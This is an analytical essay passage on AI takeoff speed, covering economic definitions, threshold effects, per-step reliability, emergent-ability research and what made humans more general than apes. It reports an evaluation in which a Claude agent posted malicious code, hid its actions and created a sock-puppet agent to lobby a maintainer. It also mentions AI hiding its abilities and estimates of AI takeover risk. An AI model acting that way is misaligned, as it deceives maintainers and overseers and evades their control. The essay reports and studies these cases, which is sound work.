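Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that could be tested against events, so he based it on world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces in a year. As AI Impacts quotes him, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled within two.

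A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. World output has recently taken about 25 years to double, which is about 3% a year. So even a "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in modern economic history. Bostrom reserves "slow" for changes that take decades or centuries, so by his definition it might count as moderate.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how little warning people could get from the economy. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, AI output triples every year, and human output stays fixed at 100.

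| Years until AI matches human output | AI output | Growth of total output in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 20% |
| 1 | 33 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 100% |

Total output rises from 101.2 to 200 in the first four years, just short of doubling, and then doubles in the fifth. This takeoff is therefore almost exactly on Christiano's border between slow and fast. AI's output triples every year throughout, but growth in total output goes from ordinary to 50% a year within three years.

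Economic output may also not reflect what AI can do. Yudkowsky pointed out that governments might keep useful AI off the market for years, as they could with driverless cars, and that an AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to use them. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's capabilities are exploding but expect growth of perhaps 4 to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years, because the economy responds with long delays. If they are right, AI could become superhuman at most things without either of Christiano's doublings occurring, and we could not use his definition to tell whether the takeoff had been slow.

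AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to look at physical technology. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in one calendar year. That number could be large long before the new batteries had a noticeable effect on world output. It would also measure speed after AI had become very broad, so it would not show how many improvements had made it broad.

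### Gradual progress can be fast and dangerous

Christiano has never argued that gradual progress would be safe. Giving the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. He also saw a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In an interview published the following week, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

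He said that the field had recently produced roughly what people might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes one of his examples, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the change. This is a smaller, less competent version of the behaviour that Christiano fears, and a gradualist would expect to see such a warning first, though people may not act on it.

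His forecast fits his 2018 definition poorly. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and the economy doubled in the next, the takeoff would count as fast. In 2018 he expected weaker AI to transform the world before superintelligence arrived. He could still be right that AI's abilities rise smoothly, but he would have been wrong about how much the rise would show in the economy beforehand.

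*Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how small steps can also come faster and faster as AI takes over more of AI research. A commenter on *Debating Yudkowsky* raised a similar problem for Hanson. If the best human researcher finds a certain number of insights a week, the first AI to surpass that person might find ten or a hundred times as many. Its owner could then take a long lead even if every insight were small.

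### Three arguments for a jump

AI Impacts reviewed the main reasons for expecting a jump and found none of them compelling, though it said it had not decisively refuted them. One reason, close to Byrnes's argument for a simple core, is that intelligence is one simple algorithm that people might find in a single, huge step. The group listed some reasons to believe in such an algorithm, including that intelligence evolved fairly quickly and that many other intellectual tasks might require mostly the same mental moves as the board game Go.

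AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and that large jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if it had strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and also learned that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that its research had missed. Byrnes's point about the small genome is relevant to the first condition. His examples of late discoveries, such as the wheeled suitcase, do not meet the second, because an invention can come surprisingly late without changing very much.

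The same argument can also favour gradual progress. AI Impacts noted that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might already be the one algorithm. In that case the big discovery is in the past, and the remaining work is mostly adding computing power and making adjustments. One would usually expect that to go smoothly.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that the first AGI might be very capable from the start, because a partial one would be as useless as half a word processor. Similarly, the first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and aeroplanes did not have to start tiny and grow to that size. AI Impacts replied that a broader measure should then jump too, and that it knew of no tendency for important technologies to begin with unusually large jumps. It added that humans are a general intelligence that works despite falling well short of the ideal. It would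 reconsider if someone found a technology that started high on an important measure without moving any broader one, or if history showed that the most valuable technologies do tend to start high.

The human example shows that a limited general intelligence is possible, but it is weaker evidence that one will come first. A machine could transform the economy with far less than human ability. For the first AGI to be unimpressive, useful systems would have to exist well below human level, and the language models of the past few years are better evidence for that than people are.

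The third argument is that once a company has made one AGI, it can make thousands of copies at little extra cost, so the total amount of intelligence in the world might jump. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused unless some other large jump came first, because copying can make an existing jump bigger but can't create one. It pointed out that nearly all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. If a human-level program had appeared in 2018, it would have spread very quickly because computers weren't running anything similar, but the program itself would already have been the jump.

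### General ability as a set of services

Hanson and Christiano say little about what an AI that became general by small steps would look like. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it comprehensive AI services. A service is a system that does a particular kind of task, such as translating text, designing a circuit or checking a proof. It may do that task far better than any person and be unable to do anything else.

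Developing AI is also a set of tasks: collecting data, choosing a design, training it and testing the result. As AI services take over these tasks, together they become a service for making new services. If a museum wants to date old wallpaper from photographs and no existing service can, one service could find dated examples, another could train several candidate systems, and a third could test them on wallpaper left out of the training data. The best candidate would become a new service. No single system would have become general, but the collection of services could do one more task, and it could be extended to almost any other in the same way.

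Drexler's collection of AI services can build new abilities for itself, and it resembles an economy more than a person. He expected the whole collection to improve as better development tools helped to make better tools, without one AI having to rewrite itself. That could still be very fast, because a large improvement in the service that builds other services would shorten the work on every later one.

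AI development has matched only part of this picture. Companies now sell general models that translate, write code and explain contracts, whereas Drexler suggested that separate products could do each job. But those models do write software, run experiments and help train their successors, which is a good part of the work of making new services.

### The problem of one recipe for many skills

General models are the main difficulty for Hanson's side. One basic method, text prediction followed by training on tasks and human feedback, produces a system that can discuss law, chemistry and cooking. Hanson had praised a project that entered knowledge by hand, and his account of many small advances seemed to imply that engineers would have to build many skills separately. Yudkowsky has since said that if Hanson were right, a model like GPT-3 should not have existed. He recalled arguing that people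 have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, yet still design cars. A reader searched the transcripts and could not find that argument, but it is a good one.

Hanson's defenders can reply that a simple recipe does not make architecture more important than content. The recipe contains very little about law or chemistry. The model learns these subjects from an enormous amount of human writing, and would be of little use without it. This reply supports the claim that content matters, but not the expectation that people would have to put the content in piece by piece. A good general way of absorbing content is just the kind of insight that Hanson thought would be a minor addition.

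They can also point to GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Others thought the difference came mostly from extra computing power and at most a couple of real ideas, and expected that somebody would later match GPT-4 with very simple code. Engineers often need many fixes to make a method work for the first time, then discover that most were unnecessary. So even people who watch the same model being built may count its improvements differently.

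#### Whose predictions did better

The audience at the 2011 debate ended up split almost evenly, with 33 votes for Hanson and 32 for Yudkowsky. One detailed scoring of their predictions in 2023 put Hanson slightly ahead, but some of its readers thought Yudkowsky had done better, and others thought both men had been too vague to score.

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, which modern AI does not use. He also expected AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains, while Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but the leading systems have needed vastly more computing power. One reader objected that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's methods than with today's chips. That may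 be true, but people found many of those methods by experimenting with more and more computing power.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. In 2008, Yudkowsky saw many different designs and expected each AI's improvements to stay with it. Hanson expected designs to become more alike, as they do in most industries, so that improvements would spread. Designs did converge on the transformer, and a better transformer can help with speech, images and text. Several readers pointed out that knowledge inside a trained model is harder to move. Laboratories mostly train new models from scratch, and averaging the weights of two networks tends to work only if they share their early training. Ideas have spread much more easily than trained abilities, which makes it harder for one architectural insight to give a team a lasting lead.

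The two sides disagree about how much AI needs human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than people without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that AI could do without centuries of human skill. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly without much knowledge. Language models are much broader and depend on human writing, which fits Hanson's view better, though they now also improve by practising on problems with checkable answers.

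Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their views more precisely in late 2021, when each gave odds that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 10%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Neither man had thought it likely, so the result favours Yudkowsky only modestly. It is also better evidence of how fast AI improved than of how large the steps were, because language models had been getting steadily better at mathematics in the years between.

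## How gradual improvement in the parts can produce a sudden gain in the whole

Both sides could be partly right. The parts of an AI could improve as steadily as Christiano expects, and the whole could still become much more useful quite suddenly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example from physics in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation.

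Suppose a lump of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each generation of neutrons is 0.99 times the size of the last. About 370 neutrons will be left after 100 generations, and none after 1,000. If the factor is 1.01 instead, there will be about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000. Adding a little more uranium is enough to raise the factor from 0.99 to 1.01. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect, in which a small, smooth change in a cause produces a large change in the result.

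A chain reaction depends on feedback, because each generation of neutrons starts the next. AI that helped to build better AI might work similarly. But the supplement also describes a threshold that needs no feedback. Several abilities may be of little use together until each is good enough. An AI could then have nearly all of them for years and change dramatically when a developer added the last one. Candidates for the last ability include long-term memory and the ability to keep learning.

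Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference between humans and chimpanzees is evidence for at least one such threshold, but they admit that nobody knows how far AI is from it. Crossing it might take a model three or four times larger, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. They raise thresholds as a reason to act early, but their main argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on them.

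### A task with fifty steps

Suppose an AI has to move a company's accounts to a new system. The job has 50 steps, and one mistake anywhere ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability p⁵⁰.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 50 succeed | Longest job that succeeds at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
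| 95% | 8% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 692 steps |

An AI whose success rate on each step rose from 90% to 99% would look only slightly better on a test of single steps. But on a job with 50 independent steps that must all succeed, it would go from almost never finishing to finishing about three times out of five.

Sudden gains make improvements hard to count. Suppose an AI initially gets 90% of its steps right because ten different faults each spoil 1% of them, and the developer repairs one fault a month. On a job that requires 50 correct steps in a row, the first repair raises the chance of finishing from 0.5% to 0.9%. The last raises it from 61% to 100%, a gain about a hundred times as large. The ten repairs are equally large, and the developer could have made them in any order, but a customer who tried the AI only before and after the tenth might reasonably conclude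 that one improvement had made it work.

The arithmetic also weakens Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version of something extremely valuable is still extremely valuable. An AI that gets 95% of steps right is only slightly worse at each step than one that gets 99% right, but it would finish the accounts once in 13 attempts. Christiano could answer that the worse AI would still finish a five-step job 77% of the time, and that there are plenty of short jobs. If AI took over short jobs first and longer ones later, the total value of its work could rise gradually even though each job became possible rather suddenly.

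### How well real models fit the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the AI never corrects a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same assumptions and then test them. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first sum right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

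Models became less reliable at individual steps as the task went on, partly because seeing their earlier mistakes led them to make more. The researchers confirmed this by planting errors in the record. Making the models larger did not fix the problem, but training them to reason before answering did. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, could do more than 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. Reasoning training is fairly close to one decisive improvement, though it worked on models that could already do the individual steps.

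Reliability can also depend on how much work the model expects to do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two reasoning models, with the main tests fixed in advance. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A developer therefore can't calculate reliability on a long task just by multiplying the per-step success rates measured on a short one.

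Zhao also explains why it is hard to learn about individual steps from success rates on whole tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the work would take a person. Under this model, an AI that succeeded at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at 90% of nine-minute tasks and 99% of 52-second ones. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, could produce the same success rates, so Zhao argues that those rates can't show whether the risk falls during a task.

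Newer models still do worse on long sequences than on short ones. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score for short ones. The score fell less when the same model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can also affect how well it handles long sequences.

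#### Correcting errors by vote

Error correction can change the result completely. One method is to have a model answer each step several times and accept the first answer that gets k votes ahead of any other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer and the votes are independent, the chance of accepting the right one is:

chance of a correct step = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With p at 90% and a lead of three votes, each step becomes 99.86% reliable and takes about four votes. The chance of finishing the 50-step job rises from 0.5% to 93%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and the system made every one correctly using fairly small models.

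Voting has a threshold of its own. If an answer needs a lead of 100 votes to win, a model that is right 49% of the time ends up with the right answer only 2% of the time, while one that is right 51% of the time does so 98% of the time. So a single change, adding voting, could suddenly make an AI far more capable, but only if its steps were already good enough. Voting also works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. The Towers of Hanoi divides neatly into small steps, whereas somebody planning a new hospital has to work out what the steps are.

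### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether language models gained abilities suddenly or only seemed to because of how people scored them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The paper listed dozens of such cases and pointed out that nobody could have predicted them by extending the results of smaller models.

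People can easily mistake a lack of scale for a missing insight. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change in design.

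*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of the sudden jumps in ability to how tests are scored. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability pᴸ. The score on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will therefore rise sharply while p improves smoothly. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

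The researchers then scored the same GPT-3 answers by how many digits were wrong, and the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smaller models scored better than chance. They also made image-recognition systems seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide steady progress. They doubted that it explained every sudden gain, because they also saw jumps in tasks where the model only had to choose a category. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that choosing the right category is also all-or-nothing, and that a model can move steadily towards the right category before choosing it.

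Which score is better depends on what it is for. Partial credit gives developers earlier warning of what the next model may do. But a payment with one wrong digit is still the wrong amount, so the all-or-nothing score may be a better guide to when an AI becomes useful. Usefulness can jump even if the model itself improved gradually.

Smoother scores haven't removed all the irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. The other 28 are not all evidence of sudden jumps, because on some of them the results were noisy, showed no trend or got worse with size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes more direct evidence from Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's overall error in predicting text falls below a certain level, and that this threshold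 remains when continuous scores are used.

### Sudden changes during training

Researchers can look for jumps more closely by following one model through its training, or by training many copies that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. They ran the experiment 200 times at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one that had not.

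As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A laboratory usually trains only one large model at each size, so it might see a jump because one run was unlucky and the next was lucky. There was also a real threshold, a minimum size below which no run succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

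The same researchers took a language model with half a billion parameters, erased part of it, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others scored almost nothing. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this split, because the two groups remained when the researchers measured the probability that each copy gave to the right answer. In a statistical test, the odds of such a split arising by chance were below one in a thousand.

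*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the insides of models during training, using ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, a model had to recognize and continue a repeating sequence. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Different runs learned the task at different times. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

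They traced the change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. To continue the sequence, a model needed one attention pattern focused on the previous item and another that found what to copy. When the researchers took the patterns from just after the jump and put them into the version of the model saved just before it, most of the ability appeared. This is a small, measured example of the last piece that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

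The models were more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3, and the tasks were simple. The saved copies were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so an apparent jump could be a fast but continuous rise. In other cases, progress is gradual even while the score stays flat for a long time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early and only much later starts to get new ones right. The internal mechanism it needs for the new examples may have been forming slowly in the meantime. A developer who monitored that mechanism might get a warning before the test score rose.

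#### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A model's overall error can fall smoothly even if the model learns individual skills abruptly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) attribute this to averaging. A model learns many things at different times, so the sudden improvements combine into a smooth total. When they separated the total error into groups of examples that improved together, they found sudden changes during periods when the total changed smoothly. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, their method identified the skill of carrying a digit.

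This favours gradual growth in generality, even if each skill arrives suddenly. The range of skills would jump only if many of them depended on the same missing mechanism. The closest known case may be the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which helps with many kinds of tasks. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work that found this ability appeared within a short period of training. It did not make the models fully general, and developers have since spent years adding to what they can do.

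*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner mechanisms of AI, concludes that the way tests are scored explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in errors on single examples and inside models. The review leaves open which changes in behaviour come from real changes in mechanism. Most of the detailed experiments use small models, so they support the claim that sudden changes can happen more strongly than the claim that the next leading model will have one.

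### When people fill the gaps

Even if an AI's abilities did jump, the effect on the world might be smaller because people would already be doing whatever the AI could not. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this objection in a written conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, while they were discussing why culture had been such a sharp threshold for humans. Ngo suggested that it was sharp because nobody else was there to do what we could not yet do. If another intelligent species had been around to teach us its culture, he thought, we would have developed more gradually.

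In the accounts example, suppose a bookkeeper checks each of the AI's steps and corrects nine out of ten mistakes. If the AI gets 90% of steps right, the pair get 99% right, which raises the chance of finishing the job from 0.5% to 61%. If the AI then improves to 99%, the pair's chance rises to 95%, while an AI working alone would go from 0.5% to 61%. With the bookkeeper, most of the gain has therefore already happened by the time the AI gets 90% of steps right.

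Ngo was responding to Yudkowsky's argument that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth relationships, and that people imagine a smooth future for AI only because they don't yet know the details. Yudkowsky expected "some weird thresholds" to turn up in AI's history. This is reasonable as a general warning, but without knowing where the thresholds are or how large their effects will be, we can't use it to determine whether any particular improvement will be decisive.

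When Ngo raised the objection about filling gaps, Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected that before general AI arrived, businesses would mostly combine human workers with one thing that AI did well, take the profits and go no further. This was partly why he expected little effect on the economy until an AI could bypass human workers altogether. So filling gaps, which makes progress gradual at first, could leave a large change for the end.

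Suppose preparing a set of accounts takes 50 steps, and each step takes a person an hour but takes the AI almost no time. If the AI does 25 of the steps, one person can finish twice as many jobs as before. If it does 45, the person can finish ten times as many, and if it does 49, 50 times as many. Once the AI can do all 50, human time no longer limits the number of jobs. The early gains are gradual because people do the steps the AI can't, but automating the last human step still matters a great deal if there is enough work to do and nothing else is scarce.

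Ngo's objection is strongest when people can see which parts of a task an AI can't do, take over those parts with little effort and keep up with the AI. It is weaker when mistakes are hard to spot or the AI works too fast for anyone to check. It fails if the missing ability can't be separated from the rest of the task. Yudkowsky gave the example of inventing a new technology, which he thought required concepts that nobody had yet formed. He said AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, could help with part of such work but couldn't invent or use the concepts. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, though he still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems.

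## What made humans more general than other apes

Humans are the only animals known to be general enough to do science, so both sides of the debate try to explain how they became so general. Yudkowsky points out that humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only about six million years ago and still have similar brains, yet only humans build particle accelerators. He infers that a small change to a brain can make it far more general, and that a small change to an AI might do the same.

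The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that humans and chimpanzees both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra part for engineering. The most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but their abilities grew very unevenly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe millions of years of slow progress followed by a much faster advance.

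To apply the human case to AI, we need to know what made humans more general than other apes. It may have been more brain cells, a new way of thinking, language or a better way of handing down knowledge, and today's AI already has some of these.

### A bigger brain of the usual kind

The human brain is about seven times heavier than expected for a mammal of our body size. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that body size is a poor guide and compared numbers of cells instead. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times heavier, because its neurons are bigger too. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is only about 11 times heavier.

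By neuron counts, the human brain is a large primate brain with no unusual part. The primate pattern predicts about 93 billion neurons, and Herculano-Houzel's group counted 86 billion. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, had 16 billion, compared with a predicted 25 billion. That was 19% of the brain's neurons, an ordinary share for a mammal. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes a later study that found no relative expansion in the number of neurons in the prefrontal region, which is important for planning.

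The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it comes from four male brains, and that a later study of five female brains gave an average of only 67 billion. With so few brains, the true average could be from 61 to 99 billion. The usual figure for chimpanzees, 28 billion, is a prediction from the primate pattern. If that prediction is right, humans have between two and three and a half times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

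In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel also estimated the number of neurons in extinct species from the size of their skulls:

| Species | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27 to 35 billion |
| Several early species of *Homo* | about 50 to 60 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76 to 90 billion |

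The growth may have needed little genetic change. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes it mainly to changes in the activity of a few regulators, which kept the brain growing at its fetal rate into infancy. But the larger brain needed much more energy. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that our ancestors added used another 360, probably more than great apes could spare on their diet. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking made this possible by providing more energy in less time. Similarly, a developer can triple the size of an AI model by changing a few numbers in its code, but then has to pay for much more computing.

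Herculano-Houzel suggested that ability might rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it might cross a threshold. The cell counts aren't enough to confirm this. Gorillas should have about three times as many neurons as baboons, but the difference in ability between them is much smaller than the difference between humans and gorillas. She thought that tripling an already large brain might have a bigger effect.

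Elephants are a problem for the simplest version of this theory. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number. However, 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and might help with movement and the senses. Humans still have more neurons in the cortex, with 12 to 16 billion against 6 to 11 billion in whales and elephants, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The cortex may well be the right place to look, but the theory is less impressive if we choose which neurons to count after seeing the results.

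If Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, the number of neurons can't be the whole reason that only our species invented science. Our ancestors also had brains like ours for a very long time before anyone could write.

### What the rewired ferrets showed

A bigger brain of the same design could be more general if the design is good at learning almost anything. Byrnes makes this claim about the cortex in *Foom & Doom 1*. Early support came from a 1980 study that found about 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex in various mammals, suggesting that the cortex was one small circuit copied many times. Later studies found that this number differs at least threefold between primate species, and found further differences between areas and layers of the cortex. These differences rule out identical copies, but circuits with different numbers of cells could still learn in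 the same way.

Another test is to give part of the cortex an unfamiliar input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) did this with newborn ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. They cut the normal input to the part of the thalamus that relays sound to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that part of the thalamus, so the auditory cortex began to receive visual signals.

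In a normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar angles, so together they form a map of angles. The rewired auditory cortex developed cells that were just as selective, and they also formed a map. This map was less orderly, with only a quarter as many points where cells for all the angles meet, and the connections between cells only partly resembled those in visual cortex.

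The ferrets could also use their rewired auditory cortex to see. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) discusses a follow-up experiment in which researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights when they had to rely mostly on the new pathway, and largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The rewired ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from finer ones, though not as well as with normal vision.

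Makin and Krakauer think people have read too much into these results. The areas for sight and hearing already have similar circuits, so one may be able to do some of the other's work without becoming a different kind of area. Detecting a light is also simple and does not require a map of edges. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex.

They add that babies who have strokes around the time of birth often have lasting disabilities, although their brains should be very flexible. When language does recover, it tends to rely on the matching areas on the other side of the brain, which normally help with language anyway. This is evidence against the idea that any part of the cortex can do any job. It is weaker evidence against the idea that all parts of the cortex learn in the same way, because a stroke can also destroy the connections that a healthy area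 would need to take over.

The experiment does little to explain what separates humans from chimpanzees, because it worked in ferrets. If all mammals have a general learning method in the cortex, chimpanzees have it too. That would support Byrnes's belief that there is such a method for AI researchers to find. But an AI with this method could still be no more general than a ferret until someone made it much larger or taught it much more.

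### Children and apes take the same tests

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are not very clever alone and owe most of their success to what they learn from others. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but had not learned the whole method of preparing it. They ate nardoo too, and both leaders died.

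Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested whether humans are especially good at acquiring such knowledge in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children should have done better on all the tasks if humans simply had more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans were specially adapted to learn from each other.

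| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | about 68% correct | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social | about 74% correct | about 33–36% | about 33–36% |

The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between cups and using a stick to reach food. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and at working out which plate had more food after the experimenter added some. The children were better at several tasks that required them to judge causes before acting. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, understand what a person was trying to do, or solve a problem after watching a demonstration. The children did better at nearly all of these.

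These results favour the cultural explanation, but the comparison was not entirely fair. A human ran every test, so the apes had to understand a member of another species. The children had also been using language for about a year, which makes it hard to separate social skill from the effects of language. Finding hidden food is also very different from doing science, and a general ability that appears at age five or ten would not show up in a test of two-year-olds.

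In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the great apes, although their brains are much smaller. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. A bigger brain may help less than people assume, or these tests may miss much of what apes can do. Schmitt and colleagues warned that because Herrmann's team designed the tests to bring out human skills, the results may underestimate other primates and the differences between them. The tests are therefore better evidence that young children are good at learning from people than that chimpanzees match them in everything else.

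### A new way of thinking, or a new way of sharing thoughts

The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed in 2008 that the important difference between humans and other animals is the ability to reason about relations. Many animals can learn that two things look alike. A person can also see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although a bird looks nothing like a dog. Someone who can reason this way can use an idea from one subject in another, for example by treating electricity as a fluid that flows through pipes. Penn and colleagues argued that animals can pass many apparent tests of this ability by simpler means. An animal that seems to understand "same" and "different" may only be noticing how varied a display looks.

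If they are right, the explanation would fit Yudkowsky's view well, because one new ability would help with nearly every subject. The brain cell counts don't rule this out, since wiring can change without changing the number of cells, but they don't reveal the new ability either. Another possibility is that children acquire much of this ability from other people. Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that children develop uniquely powerful ways of representing the world by regularly taking part in cooperative, cultural activities.

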